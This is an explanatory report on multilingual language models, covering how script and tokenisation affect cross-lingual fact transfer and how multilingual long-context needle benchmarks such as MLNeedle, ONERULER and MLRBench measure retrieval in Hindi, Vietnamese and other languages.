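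Bandarkar and colleagues gave the questions to five open-weight reasoning models, including Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. On ECLeKTic, Qwen3-235B answered 32.8% correctly when the question was in the same script as the fact's original language, and 26.0% when it was not. A shared script still made a large difference after they controlled for the model, the original language and how well the model reads the language of the question. Once they also accounted for script, neither sharing a language family nor asking in the original language itself made a significant difference. By this estimate, a model should recall a fact that appears only in French more easily when asked in Vietnamese, which also uses the Latin script, than in Hindi, which is related to French but uses a different script.

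One possible explanation for the gap between same-script and different-script questions is that models don't recognise some names in another script. A small monastery, for example, may have no settled spelling in Devanagari. When researchers began the model's reasoning with the name in its original language, the average gap across three models fell from 6.5 to 5.0 points. Unrecognised names therefore seem to account for about a quarter of the gap in this test. Training two models to consider alternative spellings also helped a little, which suggests that models sometimes have the fact but fail to retrieve it.

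These models' training text is too large for anyone to know which facts they read in which language. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, got around this by training their own models and adding 2,048 invented facts to the text, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. They then fitted a line to the results:

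accuracy in English = *a* + *b* × (readings in English) + *c* × (readings in Arabic)

transfer score = 100 × *c* / *b*

If 100 English readings of a fact raise a model's accuracy in English by 5 points and 100 Arabic readings raise it by 1 point, the score is 20%. The reported figure is the average of the scores for both directions, Arabic to English and English to Arabic.

A model with 360 million parameters scored 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 5.9% for English and Arabic. These low scores mean that a fact given in one language barely helped the models answer in the other.

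Arabic differs from English in many ways, so Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English. The copies had the same words, split into tokens in the same way, but every token had a different number in each copy. If *bread* was token 12 in the first copy, it might be token 65,548 in the second. The transfer score was −2.6%, which is effectively zero because random error can make the estimate slightly negative. Using separate tokens was enough to stop facts from carrying over, even when grammar and vocabulary were identical.

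The researchers then made part of each token's embedding (the list of numbers the model learns for it) the same in both copies. Sharing 20% of the embedding raised the score to only 8.6%, but sharing 50% raised it to 82.7%.

The two copies are a harsher case than any real pair of languages because they shared no tokens, whereas web pages in Arabic and English share digits, web addresses and some names. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the larger one did better on English and Arabic. The experiment shows that separate tokens can block transfer, but not how much they do so in a model such as Claude Fable 5.2.

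### Sentences that mix two languages

Transfer may fail because the model doesn't recognise a foreign name or because it can't state the answer in the other language. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) isolated the first problem by changing only the name. They took English statements such as "Paris is the capital of ___" and replaced the name with its equivalent in one of 52 other languages, such as Arabic باريس. The answer was still in English, so a model that connects the two names should complete both versions the same way.

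The comparison uses the model's five most likely answers to each version. The measure, RankC, gives most weight to the top of the list:

RankC = sum over *j* from 1 to 5 of *w*ⱼ × (share of the first *j* answers that both lists contain)

The weights *w*ⱼ are about 0.64, 0.23, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01. Suppose the English version gives *France, Europe, Paris, Belgium, Italy* and the mixed version gives *Europe, France, Paris, Germany, Spain*. The top answers differ, so the first term is 0. The next two terms count in full and the last two count in part, so the total is about 0.35. Swapping the top two answers therefore lowers the score by almost two thirds. RankC does not measure whether the answers are correct.

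The models answered less consistently when names were in languages less similar to English. Script was the most important difference for XLM-R, which fills in blanks, and Llama 3, which predicts the next token as chatbots do. mT5 and its relative mT0, which read a whole input before writing an answer, were less affected by every kind of difference. The pattern was similar when Ai and colleagues wrote the rest of the sentence in French, Armenian or Vietnamese instead of English.

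They also looked for where each model loses consistency. A model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates the numbers that represent every token. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, consistency fell steadily from layer to layer for dissimilar languages such as Arabic and Tamil. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it recovered from the middle layers onward, then dropped at the last layer, so the trouble there seems to lie partly in turning a shared idea into a particular output. In XLM-R and mT0, dissimilar languages started with low consistency, partly caught up, and fell behind again in later layers. The models did not all lose consistency at the same layer, but late losses were common.

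A shared script isn't essential for consistency across languages. XLM-V, a relative of XLM-R with a vocabulary of about 900,000 tokens instead of 250,000, has less vocabulary overlap between languages but was slightly more consistent. Two versions of XLM-R improved much more, especially for languages in other scripts. One was trained to match translated words, and the other on text with names swapped between languages.

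### Hindi in two scripts

Many people type Hindi in Latin letters (romanised Hindi), as in *aap kaise hain* ("how are you?"). *The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters. Most multilingual tests include no romanised Hindi.

*Script Gap* (2025) tested five models on the same health messages written in the native scripts of several Indian languages and in Latin letters. Scores averaged 5.4 points lower with Latin letters. The gap was about 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and large for most models in Kannada and Telugu. *VakyArth* (2026), which tests whether models understand implied meanings, found a similar gap across four languages, with scores averaging 76.5% in native script and 70.6% in Latin letters. But Cohere's Command A scored equally well on Hindi in both scripts, while Qwen3-32B scored 23 points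 higher on Malayalam in its native script.

Using Latin letters therefore doesn't automatically help, even though the models know English best. Romanised Hindi has no standard spelling, and most formal Hindi text is in Devanagari. The gap between scripts may also be closing in the best models. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (2026) gave models that process images and text a few worked examples before each question. Leading models did about as well when the examples and question were in different scripts as when they were in the same one, but one small Llama model lost a third of its performance when switching scripts in one direction.

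### Do models work through English?

Researchers broadly agree that multilingual models share some of their internal workings between languages. Parts that respond to a particular language are concentrated near the input and output, and the middle layers are more alike across languages. Researchers disagree about whether those middle layers use English.

Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that treats the numbers at a middle layer as if they came from the last one. This shows which token the model would produce if it stopped there. *LinguaMap* (2026) summarises several studies in which English words appeared in the middle layers even though the input and output were in other languages. One of these studies used Llama 2, whose training text was mostly English.

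Languages other than English can also appear in a model's middle layers. Work cited by Gurgurov, Saji and others found that Japanese models alternate between English and Japanese, depending on the output language. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) infers from such studies that the intermediate language depends on the training text. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), a model received English recordings and English instructions. Of the leading words in its middle layers, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese, and the word for "music" appeared in five languages at once.

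That paper's explanation is that the model holds a concept that belongs to no particular language, and the lens displays the nearest token. The lens can display only tokens from the vocabulary, so it can't distinguish such a concept from an English word. Politeness also gives a reason to doubt that a model works only in English words, because *tū*, *tum* and *āp* all become "you" in English. A model that matches the user's level of politeness has to keep information that "you" would lose.

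In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) suggest that Latin script, as distinct from the English language, has a special role. They asked models to rewrite words from one script in another. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word *kaduva* ("tiger") into Devanagari, the pieces *ka*, *adu* and *va* appeared in Latin letters in the middle and upper layers. These are pieces of the Malayalam word, not of the English *tiger*. The same thing happened with four newer models and several target scripts, though it was less common in earlier studies of other tasks, such as translation.

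The main experiments used 900 sentences in both native script and Latin letters, in Hindi and in Arabic. In Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers for the two versions of a sentence were similar in early layers and moved apart in later ones, where a simple classifier could identify the script almost perfectly. Gurgurov and colleagues then calculated the average difference at each layer, scaled it to length 1, and added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

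new numbers = old numbers + *α* × (average for Latin − average for native script) / (length of that difference)

With *α* around 0.25, the output usually changed script but largely kept its meaning. For example, the model received a Devanagari question about time management and answered in Hindi spelled with Latin letters. A direction calculated from Hindi and Arabic alone also changed Russian, Greek and Thai output to Latin letters.

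To find which parts of the model determine the script, the researchers tested its attention heads, the units through which tokens draw on earlier tokens. They ran the same prompt in Devanagari and in Latin letters, then copied the activity of selected heads from the Devanagari run into the Latin one. Copying five of the model's 1,024 heads at every step always switched the output to Devanagari. Copying them only for the first token switched it 36% of the time, and copying five random heads did not switch it. No small group of heads had a comparable effect in switching the output from Devanagari to Latin letters. The model seems to produce Latin letters by default and to need a specific mechanism for other scripts.

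This is consistent with the two forms of Hindi sharing much of their processing until a late stage. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this. It identifies the units in Llama and Gemma models that respond mainly to one language, then compares the sets for native and romanised text. The overlap (units in both sets divided by units in either) was typically below 0.3, and romanised text shared almost no such units with English. Shuffling the words in a sentence changed the sets much less than changing the script did.

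However, Verma and colleagues selected only units that respond to one language and not to others. This excluded units that handle meaning in every language, which the two forms of Hindi could share even if their language-specific units are separate. An automatic converter also produced the romanised text, and its spellings differ from what people type in chats. The two studies suggest that models process different scripts partly separately and partly in shared ways, though neither tested whether facts learned in one script carry over to another.

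### Word translations in the training text

If missing links between words stop a model from carrying facts from one language to another, adding such links to the training text should help. Sedova, Schluter and colleagues tried this in *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (May 2026), with a method called LINK. They replaced random words in English text with translations from Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, without checking whether the translations fit the grammar or meaning. In a recipe, *cinnamon* became *Zimtbaum* ("cinnamon tree") and the verb *cook* became *Koch*, the noun for a person who cooks.

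Each model trained on a large amount of English and about 340 million tokens of one other language. In the main version, the researchers altered 90% of the English text and replaced roughly half the words in it. The table shows the average accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models on translated reasoning and knowledge tests.

| Other language | Score in that language, plain English text | With word translations | Score in English, plain English text | With word translations |
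|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 43.5% | 44.5% | 56.2% | 54.5% |
| French | 44.5% | 45.2% | 57.0% | 53.6% |
| Chinese | 47.8% | 49.0% | 56.0% | 54.7% |
| Hindi | 38.4% | 39.6% | 57.2% | 53.7% |

The gains are small but occur in all four languages, while English performance gets somewhat worse. When the researchers altered only the science pages, about 4.5% of the English text, English scores changed much less, and accuracy on easy science questions in Hindi rose from 33.3% to 35.5%. When they altered everything except the science pages, Hindi accuracy rose to 35.9%, so the models improved on these questions without seeing Hindi words in the English science text.

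The size of the dictionary mattered. With all 48,195 German entries, accuracy on the easy science questions was 40.3%, compared with 38.0% without LINK. Two sets of about 480 word pairs, each chosen at random in a different way, gave 39.0% and 37.4%. Their average is almost the same as the result without LINK, and German scores can vary by about a point between successive stages of training. The test doesn't show whether a few hundred well-chosen pairs would help. Results were also mixed for Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Swahili, which have much smaller dictionaries and test sets.

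Sedova and colleagues interpret the gains as knowledge carried over from English, but a model might also do better because it understands more of the Hindi words in the questions. Gaber and colleagues used invented facts to separate these possibilities. When they swapped random words between English and Arabic, the transfer score reached only 2.2%. Word swaps may therefore help a model understand a language more than they help it carry particular facts into that language.

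A more thorough replacement had a larger effect. Gaber and colleagues converted every Arabic word into an English one before training but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. The Arabic for "The disjoint languages failed to share knowledge" became "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". The transfer score rose from 0.9% to 12.6% for Arabic, and from 1.9% to 23.3% when Russian was converted the same way. The Arabic score was 3.0% with a shuffled dictionary, which pairs Arabic words with unrelated English ones, and −0.3% when Arabic was spelled in Latin letters. Shared letters or tokens did little to improve transfer unless the tokens also shared meanings.

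*One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) found that gains from changing the writing system did not follow the amount of shared vocabulary, which complicates the idea that script works mainly through visible word overlap. Spelling English and Spanish in phonetic symbols reduced the vocabulary they had in common, but transfer between them held up. Even with English tokens for nearly every Arabic word, most of the benefit of reading a fact in Arabic did not carry over to English, so other barriers must remain.

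### Vocabulary and word order

Vocabulary may also explain some of the difficulty that researchers attribute to word order. In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained small models on European Parliament speeches in ten languages, after rearranging the words in each sentence by a fixed rule for its length. For example, one rule might turn "the robot paints the cat" into "robot the paints cat the" and reorder every other five-word sentence the same way. The rules ranged from the original order through complete disorder to full reversal.

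Irregular word orders made every language harder to predict, while reversed sentences were almost as easy as the originals. As a group, languages with free word order, such as Czech and Finnish, did not suffer less from shuffling than English or French (p = 0.55). Statistics about vocabulary and sentence length, such as how much of a text its most common words cover, how long words are and how many different ones there are, predicted the results much better. Using these, Mayer Martins and colleagues could predict the results for a language they had left out, and the predictions explained 97% of the variation across all languages and word orders.

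The measure was average surprise per token, which depends partly on how the tokeniser splits words. Ten languages are also a small sample for comparing so many related statistics, and all ten are European, so the result may not hold for Hindi or Vietnamese. But models learned reversed sentences easily, which suggests that Hindi's verb-final word order need not be a handicap for a model with enough Hindi text.

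## How well do models find facts in long texts in other languages?

Models from 2024 and early 2025 were worse at finding facts in long texts in languages with little digital text than in English, and the gap grew as the texts got longer. Most of the evidence comes from three studies of models that developers have since replaced. The tasks in these studies varied greatly in difficulty, which explains some of the disagreement between the results.

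### How a needle test works

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a researcher hides one fact (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and asks the model to find it. For example, the researcher might fill the context window with news articles, insert the sentence "The special magic Doha number is 9121372" halfway through, and ask for the magic number. The number is random, so it can't have been learned in training, and marking is simple because only one answer is right. Repeating the test with the needle at different depths and in texts of different lengths shows where the model starts to miss it.

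In a multilingual needle-in-a-haystack test, the needle (the fact to be found), the surrounding text and the instruction can each be in a different language. If all three are in Hindi and the model fails, the cause could be the instruction, the needle or the length of the text. Changing the language of one part at a time helps to separate these causes.

*Multilingual Needle in a Haystack* (Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the MLNeedle test. The other two main tests are mLongRR, from *Evaluating Multilingual Long-Context Models for Retrieval and Reasoning* (Agrawal, Dang and colleagues, 2024), and ONERULER, from *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025).

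| | MLNeedle | mLongRR | ONERULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Languages | 7, including Hindi and Vietnamese | 5, including Vietnamese | 26, including Hindi and Vietnamese |
| Needle | a passage that answers a question | one to three magic numbers | magic numbers or words |
| Surrounding text | passages on similar subjects | BBC news | one book per language |
| Language of the instruction | English | English | usually the same as the text |
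| Length in tokens | 4,000 to 32,000 | 2,000 to 64,000 | 8,000 to 128,000 |

### An English question about a foreign passage

Hengle and colleagues used questions whose answers appear in matching passages in several languages. One question is which company John Welch Jr. headed from 1981. The needle is a short biography, in English, Hindi or another language, that mentions General Electric. The surrounding passages, such as one about General Electric's share price, are on related subjects but don't contain the answer. This is harder than spotting a magic number, because the wrong passages resemble the right one and the model has to understand what it reads.

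The four models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Cohere's Aya 23 8B, all small open-weight models. They did best when the needle was at the beginning or end of the text and worst when it was in the middle. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in English, so it can occur without a change of language.

The table shows how often three of the models answered correctly when the surrounding passages were in English and only the language of the needle changed. The scores are averages over the text lengths tested.

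| Language of the needle | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Aya 23 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68% | 61% | 70% |
| German | 37% | 21% | 51% |
| Spanish | 35% | 24% | 47% |
| Vietnamese | 31% | 23% | 39% |
| Chinese | 30% | 21% | 36% |
| Hindi | 25% | 23% | 33% |
| Arabic | 24% | 22% | 30% |

Hengle and colleagues conclude that models do worse as the needle's language gets further from English. Mistral and Aya fit this pattern, but Llama 3 did about equally badly in all six languages other than English, including German. Whether a language is related to English is also a poor guide to performance. Mistral and Aya did better in Vietnamese, which is unrelated to English, than in Hindi, which is related.

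The question was always in English, so the model had to match an English question to a Hindi passage when the needle was in Hindi. The test therefore measures how well a model works across two languages as well as how well it searches a long text. Marking may also have added to the gap. Hengle and colleagues translated the models' answers with Google Translate and counted an answer as right if the English translation contained the expected words, so a name that came back from Hindi with a different English spelling would have counted as wrong.

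The language of the surrounding passages mattered much less. With an English needle, Mistral's accuracy was 68% in English text and 80% in Hindi text. Hengle and colleagues take such results as a sign that models are fairly robust to the language of irrelevant text. But Mistral may have scored higher in Hindi text simply because one English passage among dozens of Hindi ones is easy to match to an English question. Aya's accuracy fell from 70% in English text to 61% in Hindi text.

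Hengle and colleagues also gave the models the needle passage alone, to separate the effect of length. Mistral then averaged 57.9% across the seven languages. Its accuracy fell to 48.5% with 4,000 tokens of text and 39.7% with 32,000. The first 4,000 tokens reduced accuracy slightly more than the next 28,000, and a large share of the errors occurred even when the model had no other text to search.

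The study defines a model's effective length as the longest text at which accuracy stays within 25% of this starting score. Mistral's minimum is therefore 0.75 × 57.9, or 43.4%. It scored 45.5% at 8,000 tokens and 42.7% at 16,000, so its effective length was 8,000 tokens, a quarter of the 32,000 its developer advertised. The paper gives Aya an effective length of 4,000 tokens, but Aya scored 46.0% at that length, below its minimum of 52.5%, so by the study's definition its effective length was shorter than any text in the test.

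### Several numbers to compare

Agrawal and colleagues chose five languages that all use the Latin alphabet: English, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Swahili and Somali. This removes differences in script, though not in the amount of training text. The haystacks were BBC news articles in each language, and the needles were sentences such as "The special magic Paris number is: 2243738". Human translators translated the English needles into the other four languages.

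The six models included GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet, which were among the strongest of their time. In the simplest task, with one needle, the best models found the number about 96% of the time in English and 36% in Somali. The low Somali score is striking because the digits are the same in every language, so a person who knows no Somali could usually find the number by scanning the articles for seven digits.

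In the harder tasks, models had to find the largest of two or three numbers hidden in a text, or name the city that went with it. With three numbers, the best models' accuracy was about 40% in English and 0% in Somali. Agrawal and colleagues treat this as a failure of reasoning over long texts, but the models may often have stopped searching too early. If a model found each English number 96% of the time, independently of the others, it would find all three 88% of the time (0.96³), and picking the largest is easy. A model that stopped at one of the three numbers and reported it would be right a third of the time. The 40% score in English is closer to a third than to 88%.

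A model that reported any one of the numbers would sometimes be right by luck, so the score of 0% in Somali needs another explanation. The instructions told the models to reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the text did not contain the information. If the models often gave that reply, they would score zero even where they could have found one of the numbers.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that models do better when their tokenisers split a language's words into fewer pieces. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had the lowest average fertility (tokens per word) and the best scores, but they were also strong models in other respects. Llama 3 8B had a lower average fertility than GPT-4, at 1.77 tokens per word against 1.94, yet it was one of the two models whose scores fell most on the harder tasks.

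Comparing the languages also gives little support to the idea that fertility explains accuracy. Averaged over the six tokenisers, fertility was almost the same in Vietnamese (1.91) and Indonesian (1.93), yet the models did clearly better in Vietnamese when they had to compare numbers. For Claude 3, Vietnamese even had a higher fertility than Somali. The amount of training text more likely explains the ranking, because accuracy fell in the same order as the languages' levels on a common scale of digital data. With only five languages, however, many other differences could produce the same order.

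### Twenty-six languages and up to 128,000 tokens

ONERULER is based on RULER, an English benchmark from 2024. Five of ONERULER's seven tasks are needle tests, in which the model must find one or more magic numbers or words in a book. In one of these, the book contains no right answer and the model should reply "none". The other two tasks give the model a long list of words and ask for the ten most common.

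Native speakers helped translate the instructions for *OneRuler*, by Kim, Russell and colleagues. According to its code page, the templates consist of separate parts so that any word can be inserted without a change of number or gender. The needle has the form *The special magic number for "garden" is: 2243738*, with the key word in quotation marks. This design keeps the task similar across languages, but the model seldom has to recognise a word with a different ending, as it would in an ordinary Hindi or Polish document.

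The study tested five open-weight models and two commercial ones. At 8,000 tokens, accuracy was 11 percentage points higher in the five languages with the largest Wikipedias than in the five with the smallest. At 128,000 tokens, the difference was 34 points. A short test can therefore greatly understate how much a model's accuracy varies between languages on a long report or a book. The lengths are in tokens, so texts of the same length hold different amounts of content in different languages.

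Models were much less accurate on the word-counting tasks than on the needle tests. Science in Poland's *Polish language not 'superior' for AI prompting, researchers say* compares the needle tests to pressing Ctrl+F in a text editor or browser. The model can ignore nearly everything except the matching sentence, whereas finding the ten most common words requires it to keep track of the entire list.

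### When the model may answer "none"

The needle tests became considerably harder when the instructions included a sentence telling the model to answer "none" if the text contained no such number. At 128,000 tokens, adding this sentence lowered accuracy by 32%, even though the text did contain the number. Marzena Karpińska, who co-wrote the study, says in Science in Poland that the team had expected scores of 100% in many languages and that the models made mistakes especially when the instructions mentioned that the answer might be missing.

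Allowing the model to answer "none" makes the test more realistic, because people often ask about things that a document doesn't mention. Someone who asks whether a lease allows pets needs the model to notice when the lease has no clause about them. A test without this option rewards a model for always producing some number, but adding it makes the score also depend on how readily the model answers "none". If two models can both locate a sentence 90% of the time, but one answers "none" whenever it is slightly unsure, that model will score lower on the four tasks with a needle and higher on the one without.

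Many models in the study wrongly answered "none", meaning that the answer was missing from the text, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high did so particularly often. This happened even in languages with plenty of digital text, such as Chinese. Models averaged only 62.1% in Chinese on the needle tests at the two longest lengths, the fourth-lowest score of the 26 languages. United Nations University reports in its summary of the study that false "none" answers made up a disproportionate share of the Chinese failures. The low score therefore partly reflects how readily models answer "none", as well as how well they search Chinese text.

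If all seven models carried equal weight, at least two of them must have done worse in Chinese than in English. English averaged 83.9%, about 22 points more than Chinese, and a single model that scored 100% in English and 0% in Chinese would account for only about 14 of those points.

### Changing only the language of the instruction

Kim and colleagues also gave the models instructions in a different language from the text. With Korean text, accuracy was 61% when the instructions were in Korean and 78% when they were in English. The book and the needle were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the instructions.

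The result doesn't show which part of the Korean instructions caused the trouble. The models may have understood the task less well, or the Korean sentence about answering "none" may have made them more likely to give that answer. Removing that sentence in both languages would help distinguish these explanations.

Agrawal and colleagues had seen a similar effect in preliminary tests with GPT-4. English instructions worked better than translated ones for Vietnamese, Indonesian and Somali texts, but not for Swahili, so the team used English instructions in all their later experiments. Their results therefore show how well models search a Vietnamese text when the instructions are in English, and models may do worse for someone who writes to them in Vietnamese.

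### Is Polish the best language for prompts?

Polish had the highest average score, 88%, in ONERULER's needle tests at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and English came sixth. The result spread through the news in autumn 2025 as a claim about prompting. Bolanowski (2025), for example, wrote in Euronews that Polish had "proved to be the most effective" language for prompting AI models.

The study didn't test which language works best for prompts, and Karpińska rejects the claim that it did: "We have not researched this at all." In the main comparison, a model received Polish instructions about a Polish book and English instructions about an English book. It had to copy out a planted word or number, which is a small part of what people ask chatbots to do. A test of prompting would use the same documents and change only the language of the request. It would also include tasks such as writing, planning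 and explaining.

She also says that the 4.1-point difference between Polish and English was not statistically significant. One model could account for the whole gap. If the seven models count equally, a model that scored 29 points lower in English than in Polish would lower the English average by 4.1 points, even if each of the other six scored the same in both languages. False "none" answers could easily cause a difference of that size in one model. An average over such different models therefore doesn't show which language works best with any particular one.

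The books also differed. The Polish text was the third volume of Maria Dąbrowska's novel *Nights and Days*, the English one was *Little Women*, the Spanish one *Don Quixote* and the German one *The Magic Mountain*. Karpińska thinks this could explain why Polish scored slightly higher than the other languages. A planted sentence about a magic number may stand out more in one novel than in another.

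Agrawal and colleagues ran their English test with GPT-4 on both news articles and essays by the investor Paul Graham, and found no significant difference. This is only weak evidence that the surrounding text doesn't matter, because GPT-4 seldom failed the simple English task, which left little room for a difference to appear. A better check of the Polish result would use the same book in both languages, or several books in each.

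Polish did well despite having far more word forms than English, so rich morphology doesn't prevent a model from finding a sentence. English had no clear advantage over other European languages with plenty of text. The top-ranked languages were Slavic, Romance and Germanic.

### Results for Hindi and Vietnamese

Of the three studies, only MLNeedle has exact published figures for both languages. The next table shows accuracy when the needle and the surrounding passages were in the same language but the question was still in English.

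| Language of the needle and the text | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Aya 23 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68% | 61% | 70% |
| Vietnamese | 37% | 30% | 49% |
| Hindi | 32% | 29% | 35% |

All three models answered at least twice as many questions in English as in Hindi. They also scored higher in Vietnamese than in Hindi, but by only 1 point for Llama 3 and 14 points for Aya.

ONERULER shows a similar pattern for Hindi with larger models and a simpler task. At the longest text lengths, Hindi was among the six lowest-ranked languages, as were Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil. These four are the languages that the study counts as low-resource, based on the size of each language's Wikipedia. By other measures, such as the number of benchmarks that include it, Hindi is one of the better-supported languages.

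Vietnamese results depend heavily on the task. In Agrawal and colleagues' mLongRR test, models found a single number in Vietnamese text nearly as often as in English, and Vietnamese had the second-best results overall. In Hengle and colleagues' MLNeedle test, Vietnamese was 21 to 31 points behind English. The models tested in mLongRR were much stronger, which could account for some of this difference. They also only had to find a string of digits, while the models in MLNeedle had to understand a Vietnamese passage well enough to answer an English question about it. Finding an invoice number in a Vietnamese contract is more like the mLongRR task, while finding out what the contract says about late payment is more like the MLNeedle task.

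ONERULER's Vietnamese scores at the longest setting call for some caution. Kim and colleagues write that every book was long enough to fill 128,000 tokens, but they list the Vietnamese book at 72,267 tokens and the Korean one at only 12,279. Either the list is wrong or some of the haystacks contained less original text than their stated length.

### Tests on newer models

We found no rerun of MLNeedle, mLongRR or ONERULER on the leading models of late 2026. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ramos, Alves and Martins, 2026) comes closest. It reports ONERULER scores in ten languages for a small open-weight model, Qwen3-1.7B, before and after further training on long texts. The ten languages did not include English, Polish, Hindi or Vietnamese. The table shows the lowest and highest score of any language at each text length.

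| Length in tokens | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 98.1–99.0% | 98.6–99.3% |
| 32,000 | 83.4–86.4% | 94.8–97.6% |
| 64,000 | 67.0–74.9% | 71.1–79.4% |
| 128,000 | 0.0–7.9% | 21.0–72.9% |

Up to 64,000 tokens, the length of the text mattered much more than its language. All ten languages have plenty of digital text, so this result doesn't contradict the large gaps for languages such as Swahili. Chinese did as well as the European languages at these lengths, and at 64,000 tokens it was ahead of all of them. Chinese text is therefore not hard for every model to search, despite its poor result in the original study. Alibaba, the Chinese company that developed Qwen3, may have trained it on more Chinese text than the other models received.

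The wide range at 128,000 tokens after further training comes mainly from Korean, which scored 72.9%, while the next-best language, Russian, scored 43.8%. For Korean before that training, the paper reports 7.9% at 128,000 tokens, but its Korean average over the four lengths implies a score of about 75%. At that score, the model would have done as well in Korean at 128,000 tokens as at 64,000, while failing almost completely in the other nine languages.

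One would expect this if the Korean book was too short to fill the longest test, so that this test was not really longer than the one before it. Ramos and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and a misprint in the average could also explain part of the discrepancy. But the high Korean score after training and the short length that Kim and colleagues list for the Korean book also fit the first explanation. If the Vietnamese book is also too short, Vietnamese scores at 128,000 tokens could be too high for the same reason.

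Other recent work fills little of the gap. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) hid machine-translated needles in Wikipedia text in several languages, but its models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, date from 2024. *MGAL* (August 2026) is a benchmark built on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, with the evidence placed at the beginning, middle or end. Its answers range from a word to a whole document, so it tests much more than finding needles. It covers the six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) but again omits Hindi and Vietnamese.

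In English, simple needle tests have become too easy for strong models, at least in shorter texts. *Merlin* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and Gemini both scored 100% on one of RULER's needle tasks at 8,000 tokens. Each score comes from 50 questions, so the test could easily miss an error rate of a few per cent. On a RULER task that requires combining facts from different passages, GPT-5.1 and Claude scored 76% at the same length. Newer models may well find a planted number in a long Hindi text almost every time too, but even a perfect score would not show how well they answer questions about the text.

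## What do long-context tests outside English leave unmeasured?

The best-known long-context tests outside English measure how well a model finds a planted fact. They show much less about whether it can combine facts from different parts of a document, summarise a report or keep track of a long conversation. Comparisons between languages also depend on whether the texts are matched by token count or by content.

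### Equal tokens or equal content

One Tamil document in the ONERULER test is 42,124 tokens long with Google's Gemini tokeniser and 103,990 with Alibaba's Qwen tokeniser. A 128,000-token context window would hold three copies of it with Gemini's tokeniser but only one with Qwen's.

If a long-context test uses the same number of tokens in every language, languages with a high tokenisation premium get less content, but if it uses the same content, their texts take up more of the context window.

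Suppose a report takes 64,000 tokens in English and 128,000 in another language, and contains 100 passages that could mislead a model. Model A's accuracy depends only on the number of tokens, and model B's only on the number of misleading passages.

| | English, whole report (64,000 tokens) | Other language, whole report (128,000 tokens) | Other language, half the report (64,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
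| Model A | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 80% |

When the texts in both languages have the same content, model A appears worse in the other language and model B appears equally good in both. When the texts have the same number of tokens, model A appears equally good in both, and model B appears better in the other language only because the text there contains less content. A law firm choosing a model for Tamil contracts needs the equal-content result because it has to process whole contracts, however many tokens they take.

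Kim and colleagues used equal numbers of tokens for ONERULER's main results. They also ran the tests with identical text, regardless of its token count, and their conclusions changed little. However, each language in ONERULER has its own book, so neither version gives a model the same content in English and Tamil.

### From finding facts to combining them

After creating the MLNeedle test, Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues went beyond finding single facts with MLRBench, described in *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2026). They built it from bAbI, a 2015 collection of very simple English stories. In one story, Daniel leaves a football in the hallway, and John later picks it up and takes it to the garden. The question is where the football was before the garden, so a model has to connect several sentences. MLRBench scatters these sentences, in their original order, among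 irrelevant passages to make texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

Google Translate produced versions in German, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, Hindi and Arabic, with local names for the characters. Mary, for example, is Meera in Hindi and Mai in Vietnamese.

The main results come from one small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows its accuracy at 16,000 and 128,000 tokens when the prompt included a few worked examples.

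| Task | English | Vietnamese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one fact | 69% → 62% | 66% → 52% | 37% → 30% |
| Answer yes or no from one fact | 81% → 55% | 63% → 42% | 75% → 58% |
| Relate places or people to one another | 60% → 46% | 36% → 30% | 34% → 14% |
| Follow a chain of events | 21% → 8% | 21% → 9% | 9% → 6% |
| Count | 22% → 20% | 18% → 28% | 24% → 38% |
| List several items | 44% → 44% | 40% → 26% | 30% → 32% |
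| Recognise that the text leaves the answer open | 36% → 24% | 36% → 40% | 48% → 46% |

Following a chain of events, as in the football story, was so hard in every language that scores could differ little between languages. Hengle and colleagues report a pronounced gap between high- and low-resource languages, particularly when a model has to combine several facts or recognise that information is missing. The English-Hindi comparison only partly supports this. Hindi was far behind English at relating places and people, but ahead at counting and at recognising an open question. Models may have done better on open questions in Hindi because they were readier to reply "I don't know", as with "none" answers in ONERULER.

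Some of these differences could be due to chance. The main experiments used 500 questions per language, apparently with only 50 for some tasks, since every score in four of the seven tasks is an even percentage. The usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

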